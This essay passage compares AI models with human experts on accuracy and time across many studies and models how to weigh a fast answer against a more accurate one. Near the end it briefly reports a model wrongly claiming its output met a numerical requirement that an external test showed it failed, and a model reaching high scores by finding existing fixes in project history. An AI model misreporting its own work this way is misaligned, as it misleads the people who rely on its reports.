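Some studies have no answer key, so researchers ask whether a model agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) reports one such test, using 24 papers on whether a virus resembling the mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists from a group of seven answered a questionnaire about each paper, and four language models answered the same questionnaire.

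The researchers measured how well the three specialists agreed, then added a model as a fourth member and measured again. Three specialists form three pairs. Adding the model makes six pairs, half of which include it. If two specialists agree at a rate *a* and the model agrees with a specialist at a rate *m*, then

group agreement = (3*a* + 3*m*)/6 = (*a* + *m*)/2

If a model agreed with the specialists 10 points less often than they agreed with each other, the group's agreement would fall by only 5 points. The method halves every difference, which makes a poor model look closer to the experts than it is but doesn't make differences harder to detect.

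OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano left the overall agreement unchanged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it, mainly because their scores were too high. For example, one paper reported only a correlation between changes in mouse populations and rates of breast cancer. The Gemini models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on a list of criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, including criteria that require experiments.

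Agreement is a weaker test than accuracy, and the models did badly on the questions that came closest to testing accuracy. A trainee clinician-scientist had found 13 contradictions in the papers, such as figures that didn't match between sections. When the models read whole papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found one of the 13 and the other two models found none. GPT-5 also found five that the trainee had missed and reported two that didn't exist, so the study can't show who was better at finding contradictions overall.

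The specialists usually needed more than two hours for each paper, while the models needed minutes. The researchers mention these rough figures in passing, but they are enough to show a large difference in speed. The researchers say they used only 24 papers because each one took the specialists so long.

### A faster model with a lower score

In a case from the Brazilian Air Force, the model was quicker but less accurate than most of the experts. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four image analysts ten multiple-choice questions on the manual they use to identify radars and other electronic equipment. The analysts could consult the manual, and so could the model, Qwen2.5, through software that retrieved relevant passages.

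| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26.0 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42.0 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23.0 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15.0 |
| Model, answers only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Model, with written reasons | 8 | 20.3 |

The system scored 8 out of 10, equal to the lowest score among the analysts, who averaged 9.5. Dantas and colleagues write in their abstract that it "matches the human score (8/10)". The samples are tiny, and the system's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The questions also had fixed answers, so they tested the analysts' ability to find and apply doctrine more than their ability to weigh incomplete evidence.

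The model's speed advantage depends on whether it has to write out its reasons. Dantas and colleagues consider written reasons essential for checking the answers. The model took 20.3 minutes when it gave them, which is less than the analysts' average of 26.5 minutes but more than the 15 minutes Analyst 4 took to get the same score.

The Qwen model's time of 7.1 minutes partly reflects the hardware. It ran on a laptop because the air force can't send classified material over the internet, and it was too large for the laptop's graphics memory. It would have been much faster on a bigger machine. Llama 3.1, a smaller model that did fit, answered all ten questions in half a minute and got seven right.

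### Risk estimates that nobody can check

Organisations sometimes need to estimate a number that nobody can observe, such as the chance that a certain kind of cyberattack would succeed. A standard way to do this is the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and explain them, read an anonymous summary of what the others thought, and then revise their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), language models played all the parts, with five experts on each panel and a mediator. Lorenz and Fritz compared the results with three studies that used real experts.

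In one of these, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from language models of different abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points on average (16.6 − 5.0). Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, so GPT-5.1 may have shared the first panel's mistakes.

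Human experts and models agreed less closely on open-ended quantities and distant dates. When asked how many groups would carry out ransomware attacks if they had a very capable model to help them, human experts gave a median of 30, GPT-5.1's panel gave 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's panel gave 175. For how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both models' medians were about 65.

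One disagreement between the human and simulated experts came from the wording of the question. The briefing on ransomware gave an average payment of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims pay. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, while the human experts all understood the question to be about victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the models' starting estimates rose to within 6% of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz could find the cause because the models had recorded their reasoning, and could repeat the exercise in minutes. Either step would have been slow and expensive with a human panel.

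Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on estimates that could be checked, the success rates of AI agents on security exercises. Five simulated experts saw the other agents' results and estimated the missing one. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. No human experts did this exercise, so it doesn't show whether the models are as accurate as people.

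Each simulated study took between 5 and 23.5 minutes. Lorenz and Fritz contrast this with the three to four months that a three-round Delphi study typically takes. Those months are elapsed time, presumably spent mostly on finding experts and waiting for replies, and nobody recorded the hours of work.

### Experts ahead on skin lesions

Physicians did better than an AI system in a large study by Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*, which LaGrego (2026) summarises in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The system, PanDerm, analyses images and is not a language model. The study is still worth including because it had 652 physicians and 1,117 cases, far more than any of the others, and reports results by physicians' experience. The task was to assign each case to one of nine diagnostic categories.

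| | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, magnified images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |

PanDerm did better than physicians with less than three years of experience in dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument), about as well as those with three to ten years, and worse than those with more than ten.

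PanDerm did better when the task was only to separate benign lesions from malignant ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. It correctly identified 94% of benign lesions, and the physicians identified 65%. Its sensitivity was therefore about 0.70 (2 × 0.82 − 0.94), which means it missed about 30% of malignant lesions. The physicians missed about 35% by the same calculation, but the most experienced caught more malignant lesions than PanDerm did. A clinic could probably set PanDerm to catch more cancers if it accepted more false alarms.

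### Experts ahead on a systematic review

Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, gave six language models the work of a systematic review that their group had just published on a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer. They split the work into three tasks and used simple prompts to imitate a team with no special skill at prompting. The table gives the results from April 2025.

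| Task | Research team | Best result from a model | Range of model times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant papers | 50 hours | 13 of 18 papers | 5 to 30 minutes |
| Extract data from the papers | 4 hours | 93.4% of entries correct | 15 to 120 minutes |
| Write the review | 30 hours | None satisfactory | 5 minutes |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13 of the 18 papers in about five minutes, making it about 600 times as fast as the team. But a systematic review is supposed to include all the relevant evidence, and the search missed five papers. On the extraction task, DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model but also the slowest. It took two hours because it could handle only one or two papers at a time, so it was only twice as fast as people.

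Most of the drafts were far too short. DeepSeek's had 487 words, while the main text of the published review has 4,252. Several had good scientific style and a sensible structure, and Sollini and colleagues point out that this could mislead a reader who didn't know the subject.

No model could have outscored the team, because the team's own published review was the reference standard. If a model had found a nineteenth relevant paper that the team had overlooked, that paper would have counted as a mistake. Reviewers rated a section of a draft as appropriate if at least 70% of it agreed with the published version, so a different but better discussion would have scored badly. Three of the reviewers had not worked on the original review, which helps a little, but they still compared the drafts with it. The study shows how closely six models could reproduce one team's work, not how good the team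 was. A second team of specialists might also have scored below 100%.

### Why the results differ

Readers may want to predict whether experts or models are likely to do better on a new task. The studies differ in field, scoring, task length, experts and model all at once, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. Better evidence comes from cases where researchers changed one thing and kept the others fixed.

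**The experts' experience** is the best-supported explanation. Anriot and colleagues used the same cases and scoring for everyone, and the physicians' accuracy rose by 15 points from the least to the most experienced group. PanDerm's score falls within that range, so whether it beat the physicians depended only on which physicians it was compared with. Song and colleagues' nurses and Microsoft's general physicians were not specialists in the cases they saw, which probably widened the models' leads. Experience doesn't explain every result, because the doctors who lost to o1 at triage were attending physicians.

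The age of the model also matters. In February 2025, the version of Gemini that Sollini and colleagues tried found none of the 18 papers and invented 30. Two months later, a newer version with a tool for extended web research found 13 and invented none. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with the older GPT-4 on the same 70 published cases. The exact diagnosis, or one very close to it, appeared in 88.6% of o1-preview's lists and 72.9% of GPT-4's.

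Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted 92.4% of the data correctly in the February round and 81.8% in the April round, although it was the same version. A difference of ten percentage points between two models tested once each may therefore mean very little.

Newer models are usually stronger, so the o1 result from Boston probably understates how well a current model would do with the same records. Sollini and colleagues' search results almost certainly understate current models' performance too.

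**The length of the task** does not clearly explain which side won. Models won at a task that took nurses 43 seconds and lost at tasks that took researchers 30 and 50 hours, but both of the long tasks come from the one study that the experts could not lose. Physicians can usually name a skin lesion quickly, yet the most experienced ones still beat PanDerm.

There is better evidence about the length of the material. In the breast cancer study, GPT-5 found only one of the 13 contradictions when given the full papers, but 12 when given only the passages that contained them. Some of this improvement must come from the hint, since the model had far less text to search. Even so, GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the errors but missed them in a long document. The same may happen with a board's 200-page file.

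In the Boston results, o1 led the better physician by 12 points at triage, where the records were thinnest, and by 3 at admission, where they were fullest. The extra information helped the doctors more than it helped o1. This contradicts the simplest version of the common claim that models do well when the file is complete and badly when it isn't. PanDerm did worse when it received photographs and patient details as well as magnified images.

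A more careful claim is that models do well when someone has already written down everything that matters. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, a senior author on the Boston study, says the models are very good at combining information a physician has gathered, but not at the rest of the work, such as examining patients, hearing the hesitation in their voices and phoning other people. He sees the technology as "a second set of eyes". This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because the physicians also worked from the text. A doctor who had seen the patient in person might have beaten o1. A complete file is not always enough, either. Sollini and colleagues gave the models all the papers, tables and figures for the writing task, and the drafts were still poor.

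Local knowledge is the explanation for the gap with the least evidence behind it. The practitioners in EuroExec knew their own industries, which would plausibly help them do better, but none of these studies varied local knowledge. A researcher could do so by giving a model a company's past reports and internal guidelines for half the tasks and checking whether the gap narrowed. Dantas and colleagues gave their model the relevant manual and it still did worse than three of the four analysts, but it was a small model and they never tested it without the manual.

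In both EuroExec and the systematic review, the experts being compared had also written the standard. Song and colleagues had separate clinicians decide the right answers, and in that study the model did better. The skin study is therefore better evidence of a real advantage for experts than its two-point margin suggests, because the experienced physicians gained that margin on standardised cases against hundreds of colleagues.

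### Accuracy and time together

The studies with the most convincing evidence on accuracy did not time people. Song, Dantas and Sollini and their colleagues each report times for both humans and models, but their human times come from six people, four people and one research team, respectively. The models' speed advantage varied widely across these three studies. The fastest language model was 14 times as fast as the nurses at choosing a specialty, Qwen2.5 was less than 4 times as fast as the analysts, and Gemini was 600 times as fast as the researchers at searching the literature. One model in Song and colleagues' test was slower than the humans.

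The Boston results give no evidence on whether using o1 at triage would save a hospital time. The hospital could safely assume that the model writes a list of diagnoses faster than a doctor does, but not that patients would move through the department sooner.

| Source | Task | AI score | Expert score | AI time | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Diagnosis at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% | No time given | No time given |
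| Revell | Complex diagnoses | More than twice the doctors' accuracy | General physicians | No time given | No time given |
| Song and colleagues | Choosing a specialty | 59.8% | 49.1% (nurses) | 30 seconds a case | 43 seconds a case |
| *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts* | Assessing cancer papers | Two of four models agreed like experts | No answer key | Minutes a paper (rough) | Over 2 hours a paper (rough) |
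| Dantas and colleagues | Questions on a manual | 8 of 10 | 8 to 10 of 10 | 7.1 minutes, or 20.3 with reasons | 26.5 minutes on average |
| Lorenz and Fritz | Risk estimates | Close to human panels on most quantities | No right answer known | 5 to 23.5 minutes a study | Not measured (3 to 4 months is typical) |
| LaGrego | Skin lesions | 72.2% | 74.2% (over 10 years' experience) | No time given | No time given |
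| Sollini and colleagues | Finding papers | 13 of 18 | 18 of 18 by definition | 5 minutes | 50 hours |
| Sollini and colleagues | Extracting data | 93.4% | 100% by definition | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Sollini and colleagues | Writing the review | None satisfactory | Satisfactory by definition | 5 minutes | 30 hours |

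## How should a faster answer be weighed against a more accurate one?

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on eight building-engineering projects that engineers had already completed. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. The agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and took nine minutes a run. The engineers averaged 84 and reported 8 to 160 hours of work per project. A property company choosing between them has to decide whether six more points are worth waiting days or weeks for.

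The averages aren't enough to choose between the faster answer and the more accurate one, because the engineers might have scored nearly 84 in a tenth of the time, or the agents might have overtaken the engineers if given an hour. The company also needs to know how much a delay and a mistake would each cost, which depends on the project and not on who does the work.

### Tracing the speed-accuracy curve

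To find out what a judge could do with more or less time, a researcher has to trace that judge's speed-accuracy curve. For quick choices in the laboratory, accuracy usually starts at the level of guessing, rises steeply and then flattens. Heitz cites Wickelgren's 1977 review among the works that describe this shape as an exponential approach to a limit. Liesefeld (2022) gives a formula for questions with two possible answers, where *t* is the time taken:

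accuracy = 50% if *t* < *δ*

accuracy = 50% + (*λ*/2) × (1 − e^(−*γ*(*t* − *δ*))) if *t* ≥ *δ*

Before time *δ*, the judge can only guess. After that, *γ* determines how quickly accuracy rises, and *λ* determines its upper limit, 50% + *λ*/2.

Suppose the strategist has to say whether the grocer's joint-venture partner is financially sound. She can only guess for the first hour, her ceiling is 95%, and *γ* is 0.73 per hour. She would be right 73% of the time after two hours, 80% after two and a half, 90% after four and almost 95% after eight. Suppose also that a model answers at once, is right 80% of the time, and does not improve with more time. A study that stopped her at two hours would find the model better, and one that stopped her at four would find her better.

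Heitz describes an experiment he ran with Engle in which participants had to report the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH, under time limits from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working-memory capacity both did little better than chance when they answered fastest, and they did about equally well when they had enough time. In between, accuracy rose faster in the high-capacity group. If Heitz and Engle had tested only one time limit, they could have found a difference between the groups or none, depending on which limit they picked.

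Three time limits can be enough to describe a speed-accuracy curve, though people guess if a limit is too short and ignore it if it is too long. For professional work, a researcher would also need several comparable cases, because a strategist can't assess the same partner afresh three times. The strategist's curve might not be smooth, either. In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off?*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues found that small changes in speed have inconsistent relationships with accuracy in real-world settings.

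### RE-Bench and later time limits

The best-known comparison of experts and AI agents at several time limits is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. It compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. The agents did better when both sides had two hours, but the experts did better with longer budgets because they kept improving, while the agents gained little after their early progress.

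*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the experts behind the human curve had eight hours to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The agents' curve is out of date. Jiang and colleagues cite evaluations from early 2026 in which agents succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take skilled engineers about 12 hours. If METR repeated RE-Bench today, the humans would probably need far longer to catch up, if they caught up at all.

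Later tests confirm that time limits can change a ranking. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent that had to write data for training other models scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. Its scores on the three groups of tasks rose from 0.31 to 0.56, from 0.06 to 0.44 and from 0.18 to 0.62, so the group with the second-highest score at 45 minutes had the highest at 180. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds, on the grounds that producing a quick first version and improving it over time are different abilities. Neither result includes people working under the same limits.

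Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied how much time people had in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, although their 393 participants were not experts. Each participant read seven documents about a water-contamination dispute and wrote an essay recommending whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Some could consult GPT-4o for all or part of the time. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

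| Access to GPT-4o | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |

People who had the model from the start did better after 10 minutes but improved little with another 20 minutes. Those who began alone gained three to four points. The overall reversal in which people did better is statistically significant, but most of the differences between individual groups are not, including all of those at 30 minutes. A study that allowed only 10 minutes would have made the model seem more helpful than it was.

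### When more reasoning helps a model

Researchers can trace a model's speed-accuracy curve by changing its reasoning effort. In *Chartography* (2026), a test of reading professional charts, 11 of 12 model families scored higher at a higher effort setting, and the median gain was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 15.5 points, and the one family that scored lower lost 0.6 points. Raising accuracy from about 40% to 45% made each attempt several times as expensive.

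On other tasks, more effort makes little measurable difference. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, ran three models at two effort settings on 1,273 questions. Accuracy changed by +1.0, −0.9 and +1.3 points, and no change was statistically significant. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) found no significant change in any of five models that diagnosed machine faults, but it tested each model on at most 72 cases, too few to rule out a gain of more than 15 points for some models.

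An average can also hide opposite effects. In Buildrix, the average score across all agents stayed between 76 and 79 at low, medium and high effort, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 73 to 93 and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 83 to 68. Each score for a single model comes from about eight runs, so a couple of failed projects could explain much of the difference.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. When they raised its effort setting from "high" to "xhigh", it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Reversals like these were about as common as chance would produce, so the extra reasoning may have done no harm. But someone who runs a task once can't know whether a lower setting would have succeeded.

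Extra effort may also raise a model's success rate without improving its reasoning. Some of Sun and colleagues' programming tasks came with a project history that contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The original results therefore partly reflected how persistently the model looked for an existing answer. Such searching can be useful at work, but it won't help with a question nobody has answered yet.

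Longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. These models are now old, and the questions were designed to produce this effect. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests.

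DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but the researchers had not asked it to reason for longer in that experiment. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. A model may write more when it is already confused, just as a strategist may spend longest on the cases she understands least. When the researchers did ask R1 for more reasoning, its accuracy did not fall in this way. Heitz makes the same distinction for people. In his simulated data, accuracy rises as the time limit gets longer, but within a single limit the slower answers can be less accurate than the quick ones.

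A model can answer sooner at a higher reasoning setting, as one of Freyer and colleagues' three models did. On terminal tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. A model's speed-accuracy curve should therefore show measured time rather than setting names.

### Discarding the options that lose on both counts

Some options can be ruled out without deciding how much speed is worth. One option dominates another if it is at least as accurate and no slower, and better on at least one measure. The options that no other option dominates form the undominated set, also called the Pareto frontier.

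*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested two models on eye charts, each in a fast mode and a thinking mode:

| Option | Median time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, fast | 8 seconds | 64.1% |
| GPT, fast | 70 seconds | 97.0% |
| Grok, thinking | 85 seconds | 96.6% |
| GPT, thinking | 104 seconds | 93.3% |

Neither thinking mode is more accurate or faster than GPT's fast mode, which leaves a choice between 64.1% accuracy in 8 seconds and 97.0% in 70 seconds. The study nevertheless names Grok's thinking mode as one of the two most favourable options. This is defensible because it was only 0.4 points less accurate and 15 seconds slower than GPT's fast mode. The measured averages may not be reliable enough to rank options this close, especially since people recorded the times with stopwatches.

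Freyer and colleagues applied the test to 28 combinations of model and setting. Some of the models were "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. Only five combinations were undominated, meaning that no other matched or beat them on both accuracy and time. The most accurate of the five, GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort, got 96.9% right. Two others, JEV and Luna Decisions, differed by only 0.8 points in accuracy, which chance could easily explain, and by 0.005 seconds in time. If cost is used instead of time, JEV drops out because Liquid d1 was cheaper and slightly more accurate.

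Comparing experts with models usually rules out fewer options. The Buildrix agents were faster than the engineer on all eight projects and matched or beat the engineer's score on three, so the engineer had no advantage in speed or score on those three. On the other five, the company still has to choose between speed and quality. The averages of 78 and 84 don't show this difference, so a company with only one kind of project should look at the result for that kind.

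### Why a single combined score doesn't help

Psychologists often combine speed and accuracy into one number. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures*, sets out several such scores, including these three:

inverse efficiency = average time of correct answers / proportion correct

rate correct = proportion correct / average time of all answers

balanced integration = *z*(proportion correct) − *z*(average time)

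Inverse efficiency divides response time by the proportion of correct answers, and lower scores are better. Someone who takes 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time scores 900/0.90 = 1,000 milliseconds. Liesefeld and Janczyk proposed a different score, balanced integration, which uses *z*-scores. A *z*-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average of everyone in the study.

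The Psychonomic Society's *How accurate does the tortoise have to be to beat the hare?* compares 88% accuracy in 422 milliseconds with 95% in 467. The faster result has the better inverse efficiency score, which is response time divided by accuracy (480 against 492, where lower is better), although its error rate is more than twice as high. The extra errors might be acceptable in a letter-naming experiment, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept them to save 45 milliseconds.

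Dividing accuracy by time rewards guessing. Flipping a coin on a yes-or-no question takes a second and is right half the time, which comes to 1,800 correct answers an hour. A strategist who is right 90% of the time after four hours produces 0.225 an hour, so the coin scores 8,000 times as high. Guessing stays 50% accurate however little time it takes, so its score grows without limit as that time approaches zero. A rate of correct answers makes sense only if there is always another case waiting and a wrong answer does no harm beyond the time spent on it.

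Balanced integration avoids the division but fails when a study has only two judges, one slower and more accurate than the other. The slower judge is as many standard deviations above average in accuracy as in time taken, and the faster judge is equally far below average on both. Both therefore score zero, whether the gap in accuracy is one point or forty.

Adding a third judge breaks the tie between the strategist, who takes four hours and is right 90% of the time, and the model, which answers at once and is right 80% of the time. If they are joined by a committee that takes 40 hours and is right 92% of the time, the strategist scores 1.10 and the model −0.58, although neither's accuracy or speed has changed. Vandierendonck objects to the score because the same value means different things in different samples.

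These scores have a legitimate use in experiments, where researchers want to know whether a condition makes a task harder even if some people hurry and others don't. But Vandierendonck's simulations show that all of the scores usually change when people merely trade accuracy for speed. Townsend and Ashby, who introduced inverse efficiency, warned against using it when such a trade-off is likely. The grocer's board wants to know whether to favour speed or accuracy, so even a score that did cancel out the trade-off wouldn't answer its question.

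### Pricing delay and error

An old laboratory payment scheme comes closer to what the board needs. Heitz describes how Swensson and Edwards paid participants *D* − *kt* for a correct answer and charged them *kt* for a wrong one, so that every moment of delay had a price. A board's costs are different, because delay mostly reduces what a right answer is worth, and a wrong answer can do damage of its own. The expected value of acting on an answer is then

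value = *p* × *B* × *d*(*t*) − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is right, *B* is the benefit of acting on a right answer immediately, *d*(*t*) is the share of that benefit left after a delay of *t* hours, and *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If the benefit halves every *h* hours, then *d*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The strategist is right 90% of the time after four hours, and the model is right 80% of the time at once. The model's answer is worth more if

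0.8*B* − 0.2*L* > 0.9*B* × 2^(−4/*h*) − 0.1*L*

which simplifies to

2^(−4/*h*) < (8 − *L*/*B*) / 9

| Loss from a wrong answer | Model is better if the share of benefit left after 4 hours is below | Model is better if the benefit halves in under |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | about 24 hours |
| Equal to the benefit | 78% | about 11 hours |
| Five times the benefit | 33% | about 2.5 hours |

If a wrong answer causes no loss, the board should use the model for any question whose answer loses half its value within a day. As that loss grows, the strategist's ten-point advantage in accuracy justifies a longer wait. Once the loss from a wrong answer reaches eight times the benefit of a right one, the model's answer is never better, however long the strategist takes.

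The last row of the table applies only if the board has to act. With *L* = 5*B*, the model's answer is worth 0.8*B* − 0.2 × 5*B* = −0.2*B*, so following it is worse than doing nothing. The strategist's answer is worth more than nothing only if the benefit takes longer than about 4.7 hours to halve. If the benefit fades faster than that and the board is free to do nothing, it should follow neither answer. In general, acting at once on an answer that is right 80% of the time makes sense only if the loss from a mistake is less than four times the benefit of a success.

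Small changes in accuracy change these thresholds a great deal. If the model were right 85% of the time and a mistake did as much harm as a success did good, the threshold would rise from about 11 hours to nearly 24. Few studies can measure accuracy to within five points. The Boston emergency study had 76 cases, and a score of 80% on that many cases has a margin of error of about nine points. The formula is therefore more useful when a decision is clearly on one side of the threshold than when it is close.

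A model's average accuracy may also be the wrong value for *p* in a particular case. JEV was right in 98.3% of the 877 answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90%, but in only 66% of its other answers. With *L* = 5*B*, acting immediately would be well worth it for the first group and a serious mistake for the second. Solar Decide Flash's probabilities were less informative, since 12.8% of the answers to which it gave at least 90% were wrong.

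The time *t* should include everything that happens before someone can act, including checking the model's answer. In Buildrix, the engineers spent a median of 65 minutes turning their first request into one clear enough for the agents, and without that work the agents succeeded only 5% of the time. When this time is counted, an answer that seems immediate often takes an hour or two.

Benefits don't always fade exponentially. With a fixed deadline, such as a board meeting, *d*(*t*) is 1 until the deadline and 0 afterwards, so the board should take the more accurate answer if it will arrive in time. In the LungIMPACT trial, faster reports did not bring scans forward, so *d*(*t*) was probably almost flat over the 13 hours saved, and the choice should have depended on accuracy.

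Sun and colleagues instead add the user's waiting time to the model's bill at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. For one model on terminal tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting shown. This method is reasonable for a user who does nothing else while waiting, but it overstates the cost for one who gets on with other work. It also leaves out the much greater harm that a late answer can do when the question is urgent.

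If the researcher has traced the strategist's curve, the formula can show how long she should work. Suppose a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, and the benefit halves in 24 hours. On the curve in the earlier example, her answer is worth most after about five and a half hours, when she is right 93% of the time. Stopping her at four hours would slightly understate what she could offer (0.70*B* instead of 0.73*B*).

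### Acting first and revising later

The board may be able to use both answers, acting on the model's at once and changing course if the strategist disagrees four hours later. Suppose there are only two possible courses of action, switching between them costs *K*, and a wrong first step does no other harm if the board reverses it. Suppose also that the strategist doesn't see the model's answer and that the two make their mistakes independently.

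| Model | Strategist | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | *B* |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | −*L* − *K* |
| Wrong | Right | 18% | *B* × *d*(4) − *K* |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | −*L* |

The expected value is

0.72*B* + 0.18*B* × *d*(4) − 0.10*L* − 0.26*K*

When *L* = *B* and the benefit halves in 11 hours, waiting for the strategist and relying on the model alone are each worth 0.60*B*. If switching costs a tenth of the benefit, acting on the model's answer and revising after the strategist's arrives is worth 0.73*B*, because the board gets most of the model's speed and all of the strategist's accuracy. This remains the best option unless switching costs more than about 0.6*B*.

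A provisional answer can be worth using even when the model's answer alone is worse than nothing. With *L* = 5*B* and everything else unchanged, using the model alone is worth −0.20*B*, waiting is worth 0.20*B*, and acting first and revising later is worth 0.33*B*. Revising helps because the strategist catches most of the model's mistakes before they do their full damage.

Sun and colleagues tested a related procedure that uses only models. A model tries each task at its lowest effort and moves to its highest only if the first answer fails a check. Compared with using the highest effort on every task, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on the terminal tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. The higher success rate is unsurprising, because the model gets two attempts and a reliable check preserves every early success. The saving is more informative, and only four of the eight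 models achieved one on those tasks.

This works for software because a test can show whether the program runs. No comparable test exists for the grocer's memo, so the strategist usually has to check it herself. The model's own assessment is a poor substitute for a test. In one of the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the external test showed that it didn't.

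All of this depends on being able to reverse the first step. If the board has already signed leases on 300 Italian stores, the strategist's objection four hours later is no use, and the decision is only as good as the model's answer. The same is true of an operation, a dismissal or a public announcement. Switching can also become more expensive by the hour as suppliers and staff act on the first decision.

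Many irreversible decisions start with a step that can be undone. The grocer could ask the Italian landlords to hold the sites for two weeks, and a doctor could book a scan before deciding whether to operate. The board can take a step like that based on the model's answer, then wait for the strategist's answer before it signs anything.

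## How much time is saved once an expert checks the model's work?

When a model writes the grocer's memo, the strategist still has to read it closely enough to decide whether the board can rely on it, so she saves less than the six hours she would have spent writing it. If the board can't rely on it, she has to write her own. The time she saves depends on how long the check takes and how often the model's memos pass, and it makes almost no difference whether the model takes two minutes or ten to write one.

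### GDPval's tasks and win rates

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of professionals and models, estimates the time saved across many kinds of work when an expert checks the model's output. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages within each. This gave 44 occupations, from lawyers and nurses to concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation. Each model answered each released task three times, and three experts compared each answer blind with the professional's, which gave nine comparisons per model on each task.

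The 2025 win rates, 39.0% for GPT-5 and 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, are out of date. In a poster for the 2026 ICLR conference, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best model won or tied against professionals roughly 74% of the time, again in blinded grading by experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures also count ties as wins, but OpenAI's results table doesn't specify whether experts or an LLM judge graded the work, so the latest figure that clearly comes from experts is roughly 74%.

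OpenAI's later releases don't settle how much time is saved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a separate version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists among its tests of knowledge work. The results are Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor will beat another. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and Claude Fable 5 has 1,760, so on the usual Elo scale Fable 5 would win about 52% of comparisons with Sol. These ratings don't show how often either model would beat a professional. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score of any kind.

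### From 90 times as fast to 1.12 times

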